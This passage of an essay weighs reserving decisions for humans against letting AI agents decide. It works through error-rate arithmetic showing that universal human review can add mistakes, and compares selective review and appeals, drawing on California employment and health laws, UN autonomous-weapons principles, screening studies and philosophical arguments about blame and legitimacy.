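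Employers may still reject job applicants by machine without breaking this law. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that covered hiring, promotions and almost every other employment decision, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). He objected that it would require notices about "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. An applicant may need a job as badly as the packer needs to keep hers. One could argue that an employer owes more to someone who already works there, but the law may have been narrowed simply to avoid another veto.

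Another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. A hospital there would probably find it hard to let an AI agent discharge patients with chest pain, even if the agent made far fewer mistakes than the hospital's doctors.

The clearest official statement of the whole argument is one of 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons, which the countries that belong to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed in 2019. Under this principle, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This closely resembles the IBM sheet and has the same gap. A commander who sends a weapon to patrol a region has made a decision on its use, so governments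 can accept the principle while disagreeing about whether a human must choose each target. The principles are also not binding. Human Rights Watch wants these weapons to be "always under human control", and imagines having to tell the victims of a massacre that it was a product design problem rather than a war crime.

### The errors that reviewers add

None of these rules requires anyone to estimate how many extra mistakes a human decision will cause. Such an estimate is possible when decisions can be judged right or wrong. Suppose an organisation makes 100,000 decisions of this kind, and humans would get 3% of them wrong while an AI agent would get 1% wrong. The organisation could also have the agent decide and a human review every decision. Hurried reviewers might catch 30% of the agent's errors but wrongly overturn 2% of its correct decisions.

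| Who decides | Calculation | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 3% of 100,000 | 3,000 |
| Agent with human review | 700 missed + 1,980 added | 2,680 |
| Agent alone | 1% of 100,000 | 1,000 |

The reviewers correct 300 of the agent's 1,000 errors. But they also overturn 2% of its 99,000 correct decisions, which adds 1,980 errors, more than six for each one they remove. A manager who compared the reviewed decisions only with the old human ones would see 320 fewer errors and might credit the reviewers with the improvement.

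To find out when review helps, let *e* be the agent's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. With review, the error rate is

e(1 − c) + w(1 − e)

This is lower than *e* only if the reviewers remove more errors than they add, so that w(1 − e) is less than ec. Dividing by (1 − e) gives the condition:

w < ec / (1 − e)

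In the example, the limit is 0.01 × 0.3 / 0.99, or about 0.3%. Equivalently, review reduces errors only if more than half of the decisions that reviewers overturn were wrong. These reviewers overturn 2,280 decisions, of which only 300 (13%) were wrong. Even if they caught every error the agent made, the limit would rise only to about 1%, and at their present rate they would still overturn 1,980 correct decisions.

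The condition gets stricter as the agent improves. An agent that errs once in a thousand decisions makes 100 errors in 100,000 decisions. If reviewers catch 30 of those errors, they can wrongly overturn only 30 of the 99,900 correct decisions, or about 0.03%, before review adds more errors than it removes. Few people could overturn correct decisions so rarely and still catch 30% of the errors.

However, the calculation gives all mistakes equal weight, but in a hospital some are worse than others. Suppose all 100,000 decisions are proposals to send patients home, and a wrongful discharge is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital. Stopping 300 wrongful discharges would justify up to 6,000 unnecessary nights, and the reviewers would cause only 1,980. The limit on wrongful overturning rises to about 6%, so the same reviewers now do more good than harm. A hospital can't tell whether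 review is worthwhile until it has measured *w* and decided how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Humans and AI compared

Until recently, the best general evidence was *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, humans and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the humans were better than the AI, but adding humans tended to worsen results when the AI was better, as in the example. The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed more promise. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so they tested systems much weaker than current ones.

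Later comparisons suggest that AI now outperforms people more often. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft tested a diagnostic system on difficult published cases. It was right about 85% of the time, while a group of experienced doctors averaged 20%. The comparison was unfair to the doctors, who could not consult colleagues, textbooks or search engines as they normally would. The test also used written cases, so it did not measure how the system would do with a patient in the room.

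Human review can still help if an organisation uses it selectively. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, AI software scored each mammogram and sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. According to the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, this arrangement detected about 80% of cancers, compared with 74% when two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, and it raised no more false alarms. Selective review can work partly because a group of risky cases contains more errors to catch and fewer correct decisions to spoil, so reviewers can be wrong more often and still improve the results.

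In some places there is no human expert to compare with the software. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce, and is designed to work without a trained reader. In an early study, the software gave a patient with tuberculosis a higher score than one without the disease about 84% of the time. If the law reserved the decision for a radiologist, many patients would get no decision, and those with tuberculosis could infect others.

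Brown and Yamoah still want clinics to tell patients about the software, explain its results in terms they can understand and let a human override it. Patients often don't know that a machine has assessed them, and they have no formal way to ask for a human check. This proposal comes close to the answerable-party requirement with a right to human review, and it would deny far fewer people a diagnosis than reserving every decision for humans would.

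### Sacrificing people for someone to blame

In the 100,000 decisions, humans make 2,000 more mistakes than the agent would. Critics can object that reserving the decisions for humans sacrifices 2,000 people so that everybody has a person to blame. Before anyone knows whom the mistakes will affect, each person faces a 3% risk of a wrongful discharge with a human and a 1% risk with the agent. It would be strange for someone to accept triple the risk in order to have a better conversation afterwards.

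Danaher, who had earlier worried about people looking for scapegoats, argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome. Suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care and have equally good claims to it. Whatever the doctor does, she wrongs somebody. Danaher thinks people cope with such choices in three ways: they persuade themselves that the choice was not really tragic, they make it and live with the guilt, or they pass it to somebody else, who then bears the burden. Passing the choice to a machine could spare everyone that burden, but only if people accept that nobody will be to blame.

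This conflicts with the idea that value judgements should stay with humans, since Danaher would delegate some choices because they have no right answer. He seems right about the last bed. The doctor's guilt does not help the patient who is refused it, and hospitals could reasonably use a lottery. But the hospital still has to explain why it used a lottery and why it had only one bed left. Managers who had cut beds would find it convenient to describe every refusal as a tragic choice made by a machine. Danaher's argument also does not cover the man whom the agent sent home with chest pain, because his discharge was a mistake, not a tragic choice.

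Defenders of reserving decisions can answer the charge of sacrifice by appealing to consent. Some patients would rather have a doctor decide about their own health, even if she is wrong more often. If one in ten of the 100,000 people chose a human, there would be 300 mistakes among them and 900 among the rest. The total of 1,200 is only 200 more than if the agent decided every case, and the people who bear the extra risk have accepted it.

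Consent, however, is a reason to let each person choose who decides, not to reserve the decision to humans for everyone. Offering that choice works for a prescription renewal if patients know both error rates. It works badly for tuberculosis, where other people share the risk, and for dismissal, where an employee who needs the job may agree to anything. It also works badly for a burglar's case, because the burglar would presumably pick the more lenient of the judge and the agent.

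Legitimacy is a better reply for public decisions. Suppose a retired detective could tell guilty people from innocent ones more reliably than any jury. She would still have no right to lock anybody up, because accuracy does not give someone authority over other people. But a parliament could give an agent that authority. Legitimacy therefore requires elected people to decide whether to automate sentencing, but either decision would be legitimate. A parliament that keeps human judges has a good answer to the charge of sacrifice, since nobody can count the extra sentencing mistakes without an agreed standard of what a burglar deserves.

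The right to contest offers a way to involve humans at a much lower cost in errors. Suppose the agent makes all 100,000 decisions and anyone can appeal to a human panel. Of the 1,000 people it wrongs, 600 appeal, and so do 5% of the other 99,000, which is 4,950 people. The panel has time to hear each case properly. It corrects 80% of the errors that reach it and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions:

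1,000 − 480 + 99 = 619

Universal review raised the number of errors from 1,000 to 2,680. Appeals reduce it to 619 and require the panel to hear only 5,550 cases, even though the panel wrongly overturns the same share of the correct decisions it hears. Appeals do better because the people affected select the cases, and they often know something the agent did not. These figures are invented, and a panel that mostly deferred to the agent would achieve much less. Britain has moved toward relying on appeals. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British version of Article 22, allowing most significant automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention.

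Appeals work well for the credit limit and the dismissal, because the customer and the packer learn of the decision at once and can usually get back what they lost. They are less useful to the man with chest pain. He was glad to go home and had no reason to appeal until his heart attack, so patients like him depend on someone checking discharges that nobody has complained about.
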